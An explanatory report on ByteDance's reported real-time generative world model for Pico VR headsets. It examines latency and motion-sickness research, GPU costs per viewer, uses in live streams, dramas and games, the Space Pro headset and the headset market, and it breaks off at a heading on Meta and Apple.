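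People and objects that move by themselves also stay frozen until a new frame arrives, unless the headset has data on their motion. When the viewer looks around, the street's position on the display may update 90 times per second while a cyclist moves along it in only 20 small jumps per second. Antonov advised a frame rate that divides evenly into the display's refresh rate, because uneven timing makes these jumps more disturbing. For a display that refreshes 90 times per second, 18 or 30 frames per second would fit, but 20 would not.

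### How much delay do people notice?

*Perceptual Requirements for Low-Latency Head-Mounted Displays* (Penner, D'Angelo and colleagues at Meta, 2026) measured the delay that 30 people could detect. Participants turned their heads while looking at a 3D city on a large television through shutter glasses. In each trial, they saw the city once with added delay and once without, and said which looked steadier. Each participant's threshold was the delay at which they were right 75% of the time.

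Thresholds varied widely between people and averaged 33.6 milliseconds, excluding five participants who couldn't reliably detect even 60 milliseconds. The threshold fell to 2.8 milliseconds when virtual balls had to stay above real posts, because the posts made even slight drift visible. A generated character standing in the viewer's real living room would therefore be harder to deliver from the cloud than an entire generated town.

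The same people also tried to catch balls while seeing the room through a headset's cameras, and they preferred delays of 2 and 14.3 milliseconds to delays of 23 and 29. The Space Pro's reported delay of 10 milliseconds would suit that task, but only for a camera picture that never leaves the device.

Discomfort begins at longer delays. In *Effects of End-to-end Latency on User Experience and Performance* (2019), Caserman, Martinussen and Göbel had 21 people walk to targets in virtual corridors while wearing an HTC Vive Pro headset. The equipment had a delay of about 50 milliseconds, and the researchers added up to 100 more. After each round, participants rated their symptoms of sickness.

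| Delay | Average sickness score |
|---|---|
| Before putting on the headset | 11.4 |
| 50 ms | 11.8 |
| 58 ms | 12.3 |
| 63 ms | 17.1 |
| 75 ms | 22.1 |
| 92 ms | 26.9 |
| 150 ms | 42.9 |

The researchers treated a score above 15 as a sign of sickness and recommended staying below 58 milliseconds. The study was small, and each person went through many rounds in about 55 minutes, so symptoms from one round may have carried over into the next. Still, if Bloomberg's figure covers the whole trip, it falls within the range that participants tolerated well. Without reprojection, a delay of 88 milliseconds would be well outside that range.

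Participants were more tolerant of slow responses to their own actions. When Caserman and colleagues delayed one side of a participant's virtual body, participants' sense of controlling that body didn't fall significantly even at 250 milliseconds, but they took longer to reach for a cube once the delay was 69 milliseconds or more. A short delay in opening a bakery door would probably annoy viewers before it made them ill.

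The speed of the viewer's movements matters too. Kim and Palmisano (2019), in *Perceived Scene Stability Predicts Presence and Cybersickness*, asked people wearing an Oculus Rift to nod in time with a metronome. Added delay made the scene seem less stable, especially during faster nodding, and people who saw more instability felt sicker. So a slow walk through the old town would be easier to deliver than a chase.

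*Presence and Cybersickness in Virtual Reality Are Negatively Related*, a review of earlier work, reports that researchers disagree about how strongly delay itself causes sickness, but treats low frame rates as a long-known cause, particularly below 20 per second. The reported model would be right at that limit. *Effect of simulator frame rate on pilot training for high-speed fighter aircraft* adds that the effect may be stronger in headsets than on monitors, though this needs more research. 字母榜 judged that 20 frames per second would at best avoid stutter, but would not look smooth. Reprojection would help with the view as a whole, but not with the cyclist's movement.

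### How many pixels does a headset need?

According to 智东西, the Space Pro has 3840 × 3552 pixels for each eye, or 27.3 million across both eyes. A 720p picture has 0.92 million, about a thirtieth as many.

*WorldPlay* (2025) describes an interactive model that needs eight Nvidia H800 chips to generate 720p video at 24 frames per second. If computation grew in proportion to the number of pixels, generating video for both of the Space Pro's displays at 20 frames per second would take about 200 of these chips for one viewer. The real number could be higher, because in many video models the computation needed to relate different parts of a picture to one another grows faster than the number of pixels.

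ByteDance would therefore have to generate fewer pixels than the headset shows. The table gives some possible arrangements, with chip counts scaled from WorldPlay in the same rough way.

| What the model generates | Pixels per frame | H800 chips per viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Both eyes at full resolution | 27.3 million | About 200 |
| Both eyes at a third of the width and height | 3.0 million | About 22 |
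| A sharp 20-degree square for each eye, and the whole view at a quarter of the width and height | 3.0 million | About 22 |
| One eye at a third of the width and height, with the other eye's view derived from it | 1.5 million | About 11 |

With upscaling, the model generates a small picture and a faster program enlarges it and adds detail. At a third of the full width and height, the small picture has only about 13 pixels per degree. The small letters on the bakery's sign may be illegible at that resolution, so the upscaler would have to invent them and keep them the same for both eyes and from frame to frame. If the headset does the upscaling, the network also has less data to carry.

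The sharp square relies on people seeing fine detail only near the centre of their gaze. The Space Pro tracks the wearer's eyes and already makes the picture sharper where they look. But a cloud server would receive the gaze direction late. By the time a sharp picture of the bakery arrived, the viewer might be looking at the church. The model could allow for this by generating a larger sharp area, but that would reduce the savings. The streaming software ALVR has a simpler option that lowers the resolution towards the borders of the picture.

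Deriving one eye's view from the other almost halves the work, but it brings back the gaps and torn edges that come with shifting pixels. Reprojection needs a wider picture, which would increase all of these numbers.

### What would an hour cost?

Li and Chen cite $1 to $2 per user-hour from Odyssey, a company that runs world models on Nvidia H100 chips. They say live worlds normally have one user per chip. An hour on one chip can therefore reasonably be assumed to cost $2, though this is not a quoted rental price. The following estimates use the same figure for H800 chips.

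| Arrangement | Cost per user-hour |
|---|---|
| Four users share one chip | $0.50 |
| One user per chip | $2 |
| Eight chips per user, as for WorldPlay at 720p | $16 |
| 22 chips per user, for both eyes at a third of the width and height | $44 |
| 200 chips per user, for both eyes at full resolution | $400 |

At $2, an hour of use every day would cost $730 a year, more than a third of the Space Pro's introductory price. At $44, it would cost about $16,000.

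Other companies' experience suggests that $2 is at the low end. World Labs uses a whole H100 for each interactive stream and has called keeping worlds going for long periods "neither feasible nor economically viable given today's computing infrastructure". Decart charges customers $0.02 per generated second, or $72 an hour, for the successor to its interactive game world Oasis. That price may include a large profit, so it doesn't show what the computing costs.

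Companies also limit how long people can play. Oasis capped sessions at five minutes when it served a million users in its first three days, and Li and Chen reported in July that Google's Project Genie allowed 60 seconds. Scarce computing power would explain such limits, but short sessions also give the world less time to drift.

Costs could fall with smaller models and fewer computing steps. *Matrix-Game 4.0* (2026) describes a system that generates 480 × 864 video on a single RTX 5090. The system uses a separately trained model for each game, and a simple 3D version of the world gives the model the positions of buildings and people. It therefore avoids some of the work needed to generate a world from a sentence.

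#### Can several people share a chip?

The $0.50 estimate requires a model that generates video four times as fast as one person watches it. Memory alone isn't enough. In Li and Chen's test, the RTX 5090 could store four or five sessions of Matrix-Game 2.0, but running one session left only 6% of its computing time free. *Persistent Computational State* (2026) reports keeping 1,024 sessions ready for a single chip, but only one could generate video at a time.

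A viewer who stands still outside the bakery costs the operator as much as one who runs through the town, because the model keeps generating frames. Only pausing the world frees the chip for someone else. The operator may then need to move sessions between chips, which is difficult because each world's working memory changes constantly.

Li and Chen built a tool that moves a running session from one GPU to another. It moved one session's 1.67 gigabytes of memory between two H100s in the same machine in 18.8 milliseconds, and the world continued exactly as it would have without the move. Such a tool could save money when many users pause or leave, but it can't reduce the number of chips needed while everyone is playing.

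#### Why more viewers cost more

A company generates a stored video once, and each additional viewer adds only the cost of delivery. In an interactive world, one viewer may turn left while another turns right, so the model has to generate a separate video for each viewer. With one user per chip, 10,000 people playing at once need 10,000 chips.

Moving the computation out of the headset transfers its cost to the data centre, as 字母榜 pointed out. Pico has had 2 million individual users in ten years, 智东西 reported. If 1% of them entered generated worlds at the same time, ByteDance would need 20,000 chips at one per user, costing $40,000 an hour. It would need enough chips for the busiest hour of the evening and would have to find other uses for them overnight.

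Putting several people in the same world doesn't solve the problem either, because each person sees it from a different position. *Population-Scalable Multi-Agent World Modeling across Scene Geometries* tested shared worlds with up to 80 participants and used a separate chip for each one. The cost per person falls sharply only if everyone sees the same picture, as when a live-streamer steers the world and the whole audience watches one generated video.

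## What would it offer live streams, dramas and games?

Live streams would be the easiest of the three to provide, because thousands of viewers can share one generated world. For an interactive drama, the model would have to keep the plot consistent as well as the locations. A game needs exact rules and records, which generated video doesn't guarantee. ByteDance has not shown a live stream, a drama or a finished game made with the reported model, so the evidence here comes from its other products, a competitor's system and directors who use Seedance.

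### Live streams

A host on Douyin could walk through the old town while 10,000 people watch. If a viewer asked for snow and the host agreed, it would start to snow. The host could also stay in a real studio and talk to a generated character who also answers the viewers.

If each of 10,000 viewers had a private version of the town, at one chip each and $2 per chip-hour, the stream would cost $20,000 an hour. One shared town running on eight chips would cost $16 an hour, less than a fifth of a cent per viewer. Douyin would also have to deliver the video, as it does for every live stream.

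Zhang and colleagues, who built the voice-controlled character model Vidu S1, compare how much video must be generated for interactive and stored viewing. If N users each have an average demand α for live interactive video, the amount to generate grows with α × N. For stored video it grows with β × N / m, where β is the average demand and m is the number of views per video. With a million users, α and β both at 0.5 and 100 views per video, that makes 500,000 units of interactive video against 5,000 of stored video. The researchers present this as a sign of how large the market could be, but whoever runs the chips would also have to pay to generate the extra video. A shared live stream reduces the amount to generate in the same way as stored video, since m is then the size of the audience.

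In return, viewers give up individual control. Ten thousand people can't each steer the same walk, so the host has to choose among their requests or let them vote. Because requests go through the host, delay also matters less to viewers. The host needs the town to react at once, but a viewer who types a comment already expects to wait for the host to read it.

Live streams can last for hours, so the model would have to stay stable for much longer than the published tests lasted. If the host is selling a jacket, the one on the generated character has to match the one buyers will receive, and nobody can cut a mistake before the audience sees it.

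#### Vidu S1

Vidu S1, released in July 2026, is the closest measured example of such a character. The user supplies a picture of a person, a cartoon figure or a pet, and chooses a voice. While the video runs, the user can tell the character to raise its head or give a thumbs-up. The model always keeps the original picture in memory, which helps the character stay recognisable.

Zhang and colleagues reached 42 frames per second by splitting the work across several Nvidia RTX 5090 chips, but they didn't say how many. The video plays smoothly at that rate, but they didn't report how long the character takes to move after an instruction.

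On HDTF, a public collection of videos of people talking, Vidu S1 came first on all three measures:

| Measure | Vidu S1 | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Likeness to the original person (higher is better) | 0.9192 | 0.9191 (HeyGen) |
| Mismatch between lips and speech (lower is better) | 7.847 | 7.921 (LemonSlice) |
| Picture quality (higher is better) | 0.5660 | 0.5639 (LiveAvatar) |

The margins are tiny, but no single rival came close on everything. HeyGen, for example, scored only 0.4864 for picture quality.

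The researchers also used 500 test cases of their own to have people compare pairs of videos. On following instructions, the raters preferred Vidu S1 to HeyGen and LemonSlice every time, but the researchers' own table lists both rivals as unable to follow such instructions. Kling Avatar 2.0 can follow them, but not in real time.

Every training clip showed one subject in a still or slowly moving shot, and the researchers discarded clips in which voices overlapped. This training suits a single presenter facing the camera but prepares the model poorly for two characters who interrupt each other while the camera circles them. Zhang and colleagues say the video can continue indefinitely without drifting, but they published no scores for long sessions.

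#### The Spring Festival Gala

ByteDance has already put digital performers into a live broadcast without generating them from a prompt. For the 2026 Spring Festival Gala, Chinese state television's New Year show, its engineers recorded real people in 3D. ByteDance SE Lab's *How Real-Time 3D Digital Clones Stole the Show* describes the process:

1. Seventy synchronised cameras film the performance in a spherical studio.
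2. Cloud software turns the recordings into moving 3D data, using the same 4D Gaussian splatting method as Pico's walk-in concerts.
3. A game engine draws the performers from the position of the broadcast camera, which it receives for every frame.
4. The engine also receives the settings of the stage lights, so the digital performers brighten and darken with the real stage, less than 30 milliseconds later.

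One AI model creates a simplified shape of each performer for casting shadows, which reduces the computation for shadows by more than 70%. Another, ByteDance's depth estimator Depth Anything 3, prevents highlights on faces from flickering in close-ups.

Only the drawing happens in real time. The performance already exists, so a digital singer can't answer a question from the audience. But the face and dance steps are the performer's own, and a broadcaster can check them beforehand. For a famous singer, that probably matters more than being able to improvise. A host who wants to improvise in 3D could use ByteDance's LiveGS, which films people live with a few cameras, and use a generative model only for the surroundings.

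### Dramas

In a 180-degree drama, viewers choose where to look, but the plot stays the same. If a heroine opens a letter outside a bakery, for example, they can watch her face or turn to see who is standing nearby. In an interactive drama, a viewer could warn her not to open the letter, and the story would continue from there.

Film-makers can already let viewers choose what happens, but they have to produce every version. Ten choices with two options each lead to 1,024 possible stories unless the writers merge some of the branches. A real-time model would generate only the story the viewer chose.

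For dramas, the model would need to store facts about the plot as well as images. If a heroine burns a letter, she can't read from it three episodes later, and a character who was elsewhere shouldn't know what it said. A language model could keep a written record of the plot and send instructions to the video model. ByteDance hasn't described such a system, though 36Kr's sources said the Seedance team wanted to let users change a video's plot.

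Pico's app PICO World lets viewers paddle a surfboard in a video or follow a book into a historical scene. ITBear's *PICO发布Space Pro，Seedance降低VR内容生成门槛* (2026) calls this light interaction and compares the app to Douyin for headsets. Neither example involves changing a story.

#### The launch catalogue

The dramas Pico offers now are only for watching. Besides 万妖图录, the fantasy series shown at the launch, they include two other short dramas, 谁让这个文盲修仙的 and 风水天师, which their makers converted to 180-degree video.

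凤凰网科技 reported that Pico promised 3,000 minutes (50 hours) of video from Seedance Space at launch and another 60 minutes every day, which would bring the total to about 415 hours after a year. The launch text carried by 雷峰网, however, describes the 3,000 minutes as an expected total. It lists nature, science fiction, music and history among the subjects. No independent count of the catalogue has appeared.

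Some of the best-known titles in the launch text are weak evidence of what the model can do. The text lists a film set in the world of the science-fiction novel *The Three-Body Problem* separately from the generated videos, and it mentions an enhanced version of *Planet Earth III*, an existing BBC nature series.

Accounts of the planned *Black Mirror* adaptation differ. 凤凰网科技 wrote that Pico would turn the British series about technology into VR. According to Pico's own launch text, which is the better source, the project is part of a partnership with the distributor Banijay Rights on a new VR game and will include interactive play. The result will therefore probably be a game set in the world of *Black Mirror* rather than its episodes in 3D. Neither account says that Seedance Space will generate it.

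#### A fifteenth of the cost?

According to 李, ByteDance said at the launch that making a 20-minute film with Seedance Space costs one fifteenth as much as using traditional filming and computer graphics, and takes one fifth of the time. Lignel found no breakdown of these figures and no independent figures.

ITBear wrote that a large conventional production in this format needs dozens of people and takes between several months and ten months, but it didn't give the film's length or budget, so the baseline is vague. The generated film takes two months if the conventional one takes ten.

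Together, the two fractions imply that monthly spending falls to a third. For example, a hypothetical production that costs 1.5 million yuan over ten months costs 150,000 yuan a month, while one that costs 100,000 yuan over two months costs 50,000 a month. A smaller team and fewer sets could explain this. But ByteDance didn't say whether its figure includes failed attempts or all computing costs, or whether viewers found the two films equally good.

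The daily hour of new video equals three 20-minute films. If each took two months to make, about 180 would have to be in production at any time. Pico's daily videos are therefore probably much simpler than the large productions in ITBear's comparison, perhaps short clips or dramas that already have a script and characters.

Seedance could plausibly save a lot on scenes that are expensive to film or animate. In 文娱价值官's *进剧组、入片场、登银幕* (2026), a promotional article about Seedance, the head of an effects company said that a shot of a seal on a bed in the series 小城良方 would have taken about six months with conventional animation, and that Seedance reduced more than ten stages of work to two or three. There is much less to save on a scene of two people talking in a real room, which is already cheap to film.

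Success with flat video may not carry over to headsets, however. Seedance supplied 46 minutes of footage for another series, 早春晴朗, in 918 shots that averaged three seconds each. Cuts that frequent would probably be tiring in a headset, where each one moves the viewer to a new place. Immersive films need longer shots, which give errors more time to show.

Makers also have to pay for shots they don't use. In September, ByteDance added a mode for making low-resolution drafts before the final version. ByteDance estimates that this cuts the cost by 57% when a user makes four attempts at a five-second clip.

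#### What directors want from it

The same article quotes three directors who use Seedance, none of whom discusses plots that viewers can change. Lu Beike (陆贝珂), who is also directing Pico's *Three-Body* film, said that a mudslide in 早春晴朗 would normally have been cut from a series with its budget. Lu added that writers now have to merge scenes less often to fit actors' schedules.

The American director Jon Erwin uses Seedance on set. About 30 seconds after the camera stops, the crew can start generating video from the footage, and the actors soon see the river or landscape that will surround them. Erwin argued that film-makers often discover problems too late to fix them. A real-time model could show the landscape during the performance, which may be a more immediate benefit to drama than letting the audience change the plot. The model would also need to generate only one copy of the world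 for the whole crew.

Tom Tykwer, the German director of *Run Lola Run*, combined live actors with generated surroundings in a single-take film of 10 to 12 minutes. He kept the actors because he thinks unexpected moments between people move audiences most. An interactive drama with only generated characters would have to produce such moments itself for every viewer.

Cheaper production doesn't guarantee an audience either. 钛媒体's *AI短剧市场见顶，Seedance开始降价*, published in September, argued that the market for AI short dramas had peaked and reported that Seedance had begun to cut prices. Producers might be able to sell interactive episodes as something new, but they would have to pay for computing every time someone watched.

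### Games

A player in the old town might collect coins, unlock the bakery and race a friend to the church. An ordinary game keeps track of all this in its state, a list of facts such as each player's position, the number of coins and whether a door is locked. The program changes the state according to fixed rules, then draws the result:

new state = rules(old state, player's action)

picture = drawing(new state)

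An ordinary game stores the number of coins a player has separately from the picture, so a player with ten coins still has ten after looking away. A model that generates each frame from earlier ones may have no such record. The coins then exist only as pixels and as traces in the model's memory, and the next frame is a likely continuation rather than the result of a rule. The counter could change to 11 even though the player hasn't found a coin.

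This causes trouble in several parts of a game:

- **Scores:** A ranking is fair only if the same action earns every player the same points.
- **Saved progress:** An ordinary game can save a short list of facts. A generated world may need its whole working memory, which is far larger, and a newer version of the model might not be able to use it.
- **Multiplayer:** When two friends grab the same coin, one shared state determines who gets it. If the model generates a separate video for each of them, both may see themselves holding it.
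- **Purchases:** A sword that a player has paid for can't disappear because the model has forgotten it.

PICO offers developers ready-made leaderboards, achievements, matchmaking, cloud storage and in-app purchases. All of these depend on a game that can report reliable facts.

ByteDance could combine a conventional program with a world model. The program would track the score, positions and rules, and the model would draw the pictures. But the program would need data on everything that matters in the game. If a player asks for a spoon and climbs it, as in the October demonstration, the program would need to receive the spoon's position and the fact that it can bear a person's weight. The published accounts of that demonstration mention no score, goal or second player, so it was evidence of exploration more than of a game.

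#### Having AI write the game

Users can also turn a description into a game with PICO CLI, the tool for building Space Pro apps with an AI coding agent. According to PICO's developer page, the agent sets up the project, writes the code and builds the 3D scenes. The user can test the result on a computer without a headset, then publish it.

ITBear reported that the tool can also convert flat games into 3D ones, as well as web pages that use three.js, a common 3D graphics library. At the launch, many visitors tried an example about falling down a rabbit hole in the living room.

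| | Generate every frame | Have AI write a 3D game |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | Describe a world and enter it | Describe a game and wait while the agent builds it |
| Changes during play | Potentially anything the player can describe | Whatever the program allows |
| Scores and saved progress | Need a separate program | Part of the game |
| Computing during play | Data-centre chips for each player | Mostly the headset's own processor |
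| Typical faults | Drift, forgetting, delay | Programming errors, missing animations |

For most games with rules, a written program is the better choice today. A developer can find and correct its mistakes, and thousands of people can then play the corrected game at little extra cost. Generated video is better when players want to do something nobody planned.

No outside game developer is known to have tried the reported model. Developers still seem to rely on conventional tools. Of the 17 apps in Pico's developer showcase, 15 use Unity, a standard game engine, though Pico chose which apps to display.

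#### Is an endless world fun?

字母榜 doubted that endless worlds would keep people entertained indefinitely. It argued that a world is only a space unless it has goals, characters, conflict and pace. It expected a new profession of "world model designers", who would invent the opening situation, the rules and the relationships between characters, then revise them after seeing what users do.

The objection is strong for dramas, which depend on someone deciding what happens and when. It is weaker for games, since many people enjoy *Minecraft* without a set goal. But *Minecraft* players spend hours building a house because it will still be there tomorrow. A generated world without reliable memory would give them less reason to set goals of their own.

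### How would creators earn money?

ByteDance has announced no payment scheme for worlds made with the reported model, but its existing programmes suggest how creators might earn money. Pico's developer page directs people who build apps with AI to a site called Vibe Lab, which offers unspecified "rewards", and to the PICO Store for sales. Pico's services for developers include subscriptions and in-app purchases. The page doesn't give the share of income that creators keep.

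ByteDance's cloud business offers up to a million yuan in support per project for films, series and animation made with Seedance, 文娱价值官 reported. The support includes computing credits and publicity, so a creator may receive much less in cash.

Someone would also have to pay for the computing each time people use a world. At $2 per user-hour, the computing for 5,000 people playing for an hour each would cost $10,000. If the creator had to pay, a popular world could be ruinous unless it earned more than $2 an hour from each player. ByteDance could cover the cost from advertising or charge players by the hour, but it has announced neither.

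Headsets alone would give creators a small market. Companies shipped 548,000 VR and mixed-reality headsets worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, according to IDC figures cited by 字母榜. A shared world on a Douyin live stream could reach far more people, and its creator could earn money from them without paying for a separate world for each viewer.

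## Can ByteDance use it to challenge Meta and Apple in headsets?

Bloomberg wrote that the reported model could open a new front in ByteDance's rivalry with Meta and Apple. The text carried by The Star explains how that might happen, though it names no source for the argument:

1. A data centre generates the world, so the headset needs less processing power.
2. A headset with less processing power can be simpler and cheaper, so more people can afford one.
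3. Once new worlds are quick to make, buyers care less about hardware specifications. The advantage passes to companies with good AI models, computing infrastructure and platforms for distributing content.

ByteDance already has all three of those strengths, as TNW pointed out. But so does Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and develops its own AI models. A shift away from hardware would hurt Apple more than Meta.

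Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that Zhang sees the model as a "flywheel", a business term for products that keep bringing each other customers. Bloomberg didn't spell out the steps, but a creator might use the model to make the old town, which people would see on Douyin. Some of them would buy a Pico headset to walk around in it. The larger headset audience would attract more creators, who would make more worlds, and all of this would bring work to ByteDance's cloud business.

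### Would cloud generation make headsets cheaper?

The model would remove some costs, but probably not the biggest one. A headset that shows generated worlds still needs displays, lenses, cameras to track the wearer's movements, and a chip to decode the video and shift it as the head turns. According to heise's *Pico announces spatial operating system and premium VR headset* (2026), the most expensive component of Apple's Vision Pro is its OLED microdisplays. The Space Pro uses the same type of display.

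A data centre could replace only part of the Space Pro's computing hardware. According to the launch text carried by 雷峰网, a Qualcomm Snapdragon chip runs the system and apps and draws the graphics, while ByteDance's own Luna chip processes data from 12 cameras and a depth sensor. The cloud could take over much of the drawing, but Luna's work has to stay close to the wearer, because the wearer sees the real room through those cameras and would notice a longer delay.

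Cheaper displays would save more, and cloud generation might make them acceptable. If the model generates only 13 pixels per degree to save computation, a display that can show 40 adds little. The Space Pro's predecessor, the Pico 4 Ultra, may therefore be closer to the headset in Bloomberg's argument. It cost £529 in Britain, according to GamesRadar+'s *Pico 4 Ultra review*. ByteDance has not said whether the reported model would work with the Pico 4 Ultra.

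If streaming let Pico cut a headset's price by $500, ByteDance's computing costs of $2 an hour would use up the saving after 250 hours. That could still be worthwhile, since a high price puts people off before they try the headset, and heavy users might accept a subscription.

### How good is the Space Pro?

Pico's first headset since Bloomberg's report is its most expensive consumer device so far. The version with 256 gigabytes of storage normally costs 15,999 yuan, or about $2,400, and the 512-gigabyte version costs 17,499 yuan, according to TechNode. Pico offered an introductory price of 13,499 yuan on only 5,000 headsets, 1,000 a day for five days. Even that price was more than three times the predecessor's, 字母榜 reported.

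The table compares the Space Pro with the current Vision Pro and Meta's Quest 3.

| | Pico Space Pro | Apple Vision Pro | Meta Quest 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the headset | 264 g | 750–800 g | 515 g |
| Pixels across both eyes | 27.3 million | 23 million | 9.1 million |
| Horizontal field of view | 105° | Not published by Apple | 110° |
| Highest refresh rate | 90 Hz | 120 Hz | 120 Hz |
| Main processor | In a separate box | In the headset | In the headset |
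| Battery | In the same box | Separate | In the headset |

The Space Pro is lighter and has a sharper display than the Quest 3 and the Vision Pro, but both rivals can refresh their displays more often, and the much cheaper Quest 3 has a slightly wider field of view. Sources disagree about how much sharper the Space Pro is than the Vision Pro. 智东西 reported that Pico, at the launch, put its own headset at an average of 40 pixels per degree and Apple's at just over 39, while heise put Apple's at around 34.

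#### A third or half the weight of a Vision Pro?

Chinese reports differ on how light the Space Pro is. 智东西 wrote that it weighs less than a third as much as the Vision Pro, while 字母榜 wrote that it weighs less than half as much as the first version. ifanr wrote that wearing a Vision Pro is like wearing two and a half Space Pros.

How the Space Pro's weight compares with the Vision Pro's depends on the version of the Vision Pro and on its headband and face cushion. Pico's launch presentation listed the current version at 750 to 800 grams, according to *头显寒冬，PICO回春*, an opinion column by 旧叔笔谈 (2026) on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体. The Space Pro weighs 35% of the lower figure and 33% of the higher. "Less than a third" is correct only if the Vision Pro weighs more than 792 grams. The first version weighed a little over 600 grams, so 字母榜 was right that the Space Pro is less than half its weight.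 ifanr's comparison implies a Vision Pro weight of 660 grams, which fits neither version well.

Pico achieved the low weight by moving the battery and both chips into a box that the wearer keeps in a pocket or puts on a table. A cable 4.2 millimetres thick runs from the box to the back of the head. The 264 grams exclude the box and cable, while the Quest 3's 515 grams include everything.

#### Reviews

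No full independent review of the Space Pro was known by early December. A 智东西 reporter who had also worn a Vision Pro tried it at the launch event and said it felt clearly lighter and more comfortable than Apple's headset. The reporter also found the text sharper, the view noticeably wider and the delay almost imperceptible. These first impressions are useful, but the session was too short to show whether the cable becomes annoying after a week.

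Pico also cites the testing company SGS, which assessed the headset over 120 minutes of wear and gave it a quality mark. 智东西 reported that people could wear it comfortably for more than two hours. Neither Pico nor 智东西 says how many people tested it or what they did while wearing it.

### Does the Space Pro contradict the plan?

Bloomberg's argument is for a headset with less processing power, but the Space Pro has more. Pico says its graphics performance is 127% higher than that of the XR2 Gen 2, the Qualcomm chip in the Quest 3 and the Pico 4 Ultra. According to 智东西, Pico called the Space Pro a product made "regardless of cost".

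But this probably only delays a cheap headset, because ByteDance began developing the Space Pro's hardware long before Bloomberg reported the AI plan. The company decided to develop the Luna chip in 2022 and received the first finished units in 2024, 旧叔笔谈 wrote. A later, cheaper headset could use the same chip without ByteDance paying to develop it again.

Selling an expensive headset first also has advantages. Developers and enthusiasts can try generated worlds on good hardware, and ByteDance can learn how people use them while the audience is small enough to serve. heise expected developers, enthusiasts and businesses to be the main customers, and described the headset as a change of course for Pico, whose previous model had competed with the Quest 3.

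Still, Pico has announced no cheaper successor. Its head, Li Xiaokai, told journalists that the Space Pro has to handle work, films, entertainment and creation, so its hardware can't have a weak point. Pico would have to abandon that aim to make a simple headset that only displays video from a data centre. It can't easily cut the Space Pro's price either, since 字母榜 estimated, without listing component costs, that the hardware already earns little profit.

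The component shortage that Road to VR described makes any cheap headset harder to sell at a profit, but it slightly strengthens the case for streaming, because a headset that does most of its computing in the cloud could work with less than the Space Pro's 16 gigabytes of memory.

### What happened the first time ByteDance tried?

ByteDance's interest in headsets predates generative video. In 2020, its engineers secretly worked on augmented-reality glasses, as Osawa reported in *ByteDance’s VR Unit Stumbles in Early Effort to Challenge Meta*. The following year, ByteDance bought Pico for 9 billion yuan.

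The company then tried to sell headsets the way it had promoted apps. According to 字母榜, it paid for advertising, subsidised content and bought film and game rights, but the market grew more slowly than it had hoped. At the end of 2023 it gave up on rapid growth. Many in the industry thought ByteDance was abandoning Pico, but Yang Zhenyuan, a ByteDance vice-president for technology, later said the company had cut the marketing budget to concentrate on the product.

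The next headset, the Pico 4 Ultra, came out in August 2024. TechRadar's *Pico 4 Ultra review* praised its specifications for the price but criticised its lack of major exclusive software, a familiar weakness. GamesRadar+ considered it a true rival to the Quest 3 in Europe and Asia.

Li took over from Pico's founder, Zhou Hongwei, in July 2026. According to TechNode's *ByteDance's PICO changes head as it prepares new MR device* (2026), Li had joined in 2021 and overseen the core technology, and the company did not expect the change to affect its strategy. The model was first reported less than two months later.

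Over ten years, Pico has gained about 2 million individual users and 13,000 business customers. The business side may be healthier. Li told journalists that Pico works with more than 160 robotics companies and that its business in robotics and other physical AI had grown about tenfold since 2025. These customers give Pico a reason to exist even without a consumer boom, but they do little for the flywheel because robotics companies don't buy headsets for entertainment such as short dramas.

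### Would the flywheel turn?

Pico has good reason to start with content. Li named "five Cs" as the industry's biggest challenges: content three times, then comfort and cost. Apple's experience with the Vision Pro supports him. 旧叔笔谈 described a vicious circle in which developers earned little because few headsets sold, so they made fewer apps, and people had less reason to buy the device.

Generated worlds could partly break that circle by giving ByteDance some content without waiting for developers. 旧叔笔谈 noted of Seedance Space that generated video gives people something to watch, but office work, games and everyday apps still depend on developers. The reported model would add interaction, but it wouldn't provide the dependable records that many games and all office software need.

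The link from Douyin to Pico is weaker. Viewers can enjoy a live-streamed world on their phones without buying anything, and a flat clip can't show them what the depth would feel like. ByteDance already owned Douyin during its first attempt, and the app's huge audience didn't make headsets popular. This time the headset is better and the content is cheaper to make, but the headset costs much more.

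Pico's audience is also too small to give the other businesses much in return. Its 2 million users equal about 1% of Doubao's daily users. Creators who want an audience will make worlds for phones first and treat the headset as an extra.

The computing cost of private worlds is another problem. If ByteDance gives these worlds away to sell headsets, its losses will grow as more people use them, but fewer people will try them if it charges.

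Pico must also compete for money within ByteDance. 字母榜 wrote that ByteDance now watches returns closely and that spatial computing is far from its main business. The Space Pro is unlikely to recover its costs from hardware sales soon, so Zhang's support matters. Li gave no sales target that journalists could publish, and said Pico also cared whether buyers kept using the device.

### How large is the market?

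Companies shipped 548,000 virtual- and mixed-reality headsets in the second quarter of 2026, 23.3% fewer than a year earlier, according to figures from the market research firm IDC in 每日经济新闻's *IDC：二季度全球智能眼镜市场出货量同比增长35.3%* (2026). Mixed-reality headsets like the Space Pro can also show the real room with virtual objects added.

| Type of device | Shipments, second quarter of 2026 | Change from a year earlier |
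|---|---|---|
| Virtual- and mixed-reality headsets | 548,000 | −23.3% |
| Glasses with displays | 505,000 | +75.7% |
| Glasses with audio, or audio and a camera, but no display | 2,494,000 | +54.0% |

Meta had 89.6% of mixed-reality headset shipments, ByteDance 6.8% and Apple 2.6%, according to IDC's *Augmented and Virtual Reality Headsets Market Insights* (2026). Combined with the figures above, these shares come to about 465,000 headsets for Meta, 35,000 for ByteDance and 13,000 for Apple. ByteDance was already well ahead of Apple in units, with a cheaper headset that was almost two years old, but Meta shipped about 13 times as many as ByteDance.

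Another research firm, Omdia, found an even steeper fall. Telecompaper's *Global XR headwear shipments fall 39% in H1 on headset slump* reported Omdia's finding that combined shipments of headsets and display glasses dropped 38.7% in the first half of the year, to 1.9 million, while the glasses' share rose from 10.2% to 25.8%. Headset shipments alone fell by about half. Omdia's figures cover a longer period and use different categories, so they don't contradict IDC's.

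Shipments of glasses without displays have grown quickly. In *Smart Glasses Surge*, an analysis for IDC, Ubrani (2026) put them at about 2.25 million in the first quarter, up 167%, compared with 2.7 million in all of 2024. These glasses can play music, take photographs and answer questions, but they can't put the wearer inside a generated town. They compete with headsets mainly for companies' money and engineers.

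ByteDance is also exploring AI glasses, though Li said they were still in early research. He thinks current glasses can't offer immersive stories or a detailed understanding of the space around the wearer. Glasses aren't certain to succeed in China either. Shipments of all smart eyewear there fell 8.0% in the second quarter, to 611,000, the first decline, according to 东方财富网's *机构：二季度全球智能眼镜市场出货量同比增长35.3% 中国市场首现负增长* (2026).

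### What are Meta and Apple doing?

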